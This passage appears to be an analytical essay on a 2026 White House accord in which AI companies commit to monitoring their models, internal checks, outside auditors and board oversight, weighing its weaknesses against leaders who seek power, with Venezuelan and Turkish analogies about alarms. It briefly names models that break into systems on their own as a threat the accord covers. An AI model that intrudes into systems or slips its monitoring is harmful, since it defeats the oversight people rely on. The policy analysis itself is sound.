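On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the reports. According to The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the accord is voluntary, carries no penalties, puts no agency in charge of compliance, and does not specify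 who the auditors are or what they must test.

A leader with hidden aims could sign the document as easily as anyone else, so signing it was little evidence of good intentions. The document singles out cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems on their own. A chief executive who directs a model to serve his own ends is a different problem, and a board committee may not be able to stop him if he controls the votes that elect the board.

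Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to dates for carrying out the accord. They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities at about the same time, 120 days after Trump announced it on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

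Public dates are better than a general promise because they make a failure easier to see. But the accord may have weakened an earlier commitment. OpenAI says its November programme supports what it agreed to at the White House, and Mowshowitz notes that the programme does not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September, which went much further.

### Leaders who fight back and alarms that backfire

A determined leader can remove many of these limits. Most presidents who tried to get around their term limits succeeded, and a founder who controls the board could end an evaluator's contract far more easily. But a limit can be useful even if a leader eventually removes it, because removing it takes time and usually leaves evidence. People who have agreed beforehand how to respond can then act together. Without such an agreement, each of them has to guess whether the others are worried too.

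A limit is also worth more if the company cannot lift it alone. OpenAI left its nonprofit in control after talks with state officials it had not appointed, whereas Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without asking anyone. Limits that a company cannot lift alone are probably easier to set up now than after AI systems can do the work of the staff and officials who might object.

False alarms also do damage, and even a well-founded alarm can backfire. *Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) describes how this happened in Venezuela. Chávez's opponents treated him as an imminent threat and tried to remove him in 2002 and 2003 through a military coup, a general strike and mass protests. When that failed, they called the 2004 recall vote fraudulent, then struggled to get their supporters to the polls, and boycotted the 2005 legislative elections. This opened the way for Chávez's party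 to take complete control of the legislature and the Supreme Court.

Turkey shows the harm the opposite mistake can do. The government's 2010 constitutional package contained 26 amendments, most of them uncontroversial, but a few made it possible to pack the courts. Many supporters of democracy judged the package amendment by amendment and decided that the good outweighed the bad. Somer and McCoy also describe voters who distrusted the government but voted yes because they thought a defeat would make it more authoritarian. A board that has to approve a restructuring could avoid this mistake by voting separately on the parts that raise money and the parts that weaken oversight.

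In an AI company, a mistaken alarm could push out a careful founder and let a careless one take the lead. It may also intensify the race it was meant to prevent, because people who fear that a rival will seize power often decide to get there first. OpenAI's founders feared a dictatorship under the head of DeepMind. Some people will use the fear to put their friends in charge. They gain far more from an accusation if it leads to a dismissal than if it leads to an audit, which is another reason to keep the first response mild.

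Judgements of character remain useful for deciding whom to examine. Suppose outsiders have time to examine only about five of the 20 leaders closely. On average, they will include 0.5 of the two with the ambition if they choose at random, and 1.2 if they choose those the screen flagged. Most of the people they examine will be harmless either way, so a harmless person must be able to pass the examination without lasting injury.

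The screen should also shift from judging leaders' character to checking their conduct as soon as it can. For example, Murati's testimony about a safety review is a reason to request a list of every model that skipped a review, with the name of the person who approved each omission, though it proves nothing about what Altman wants from power.
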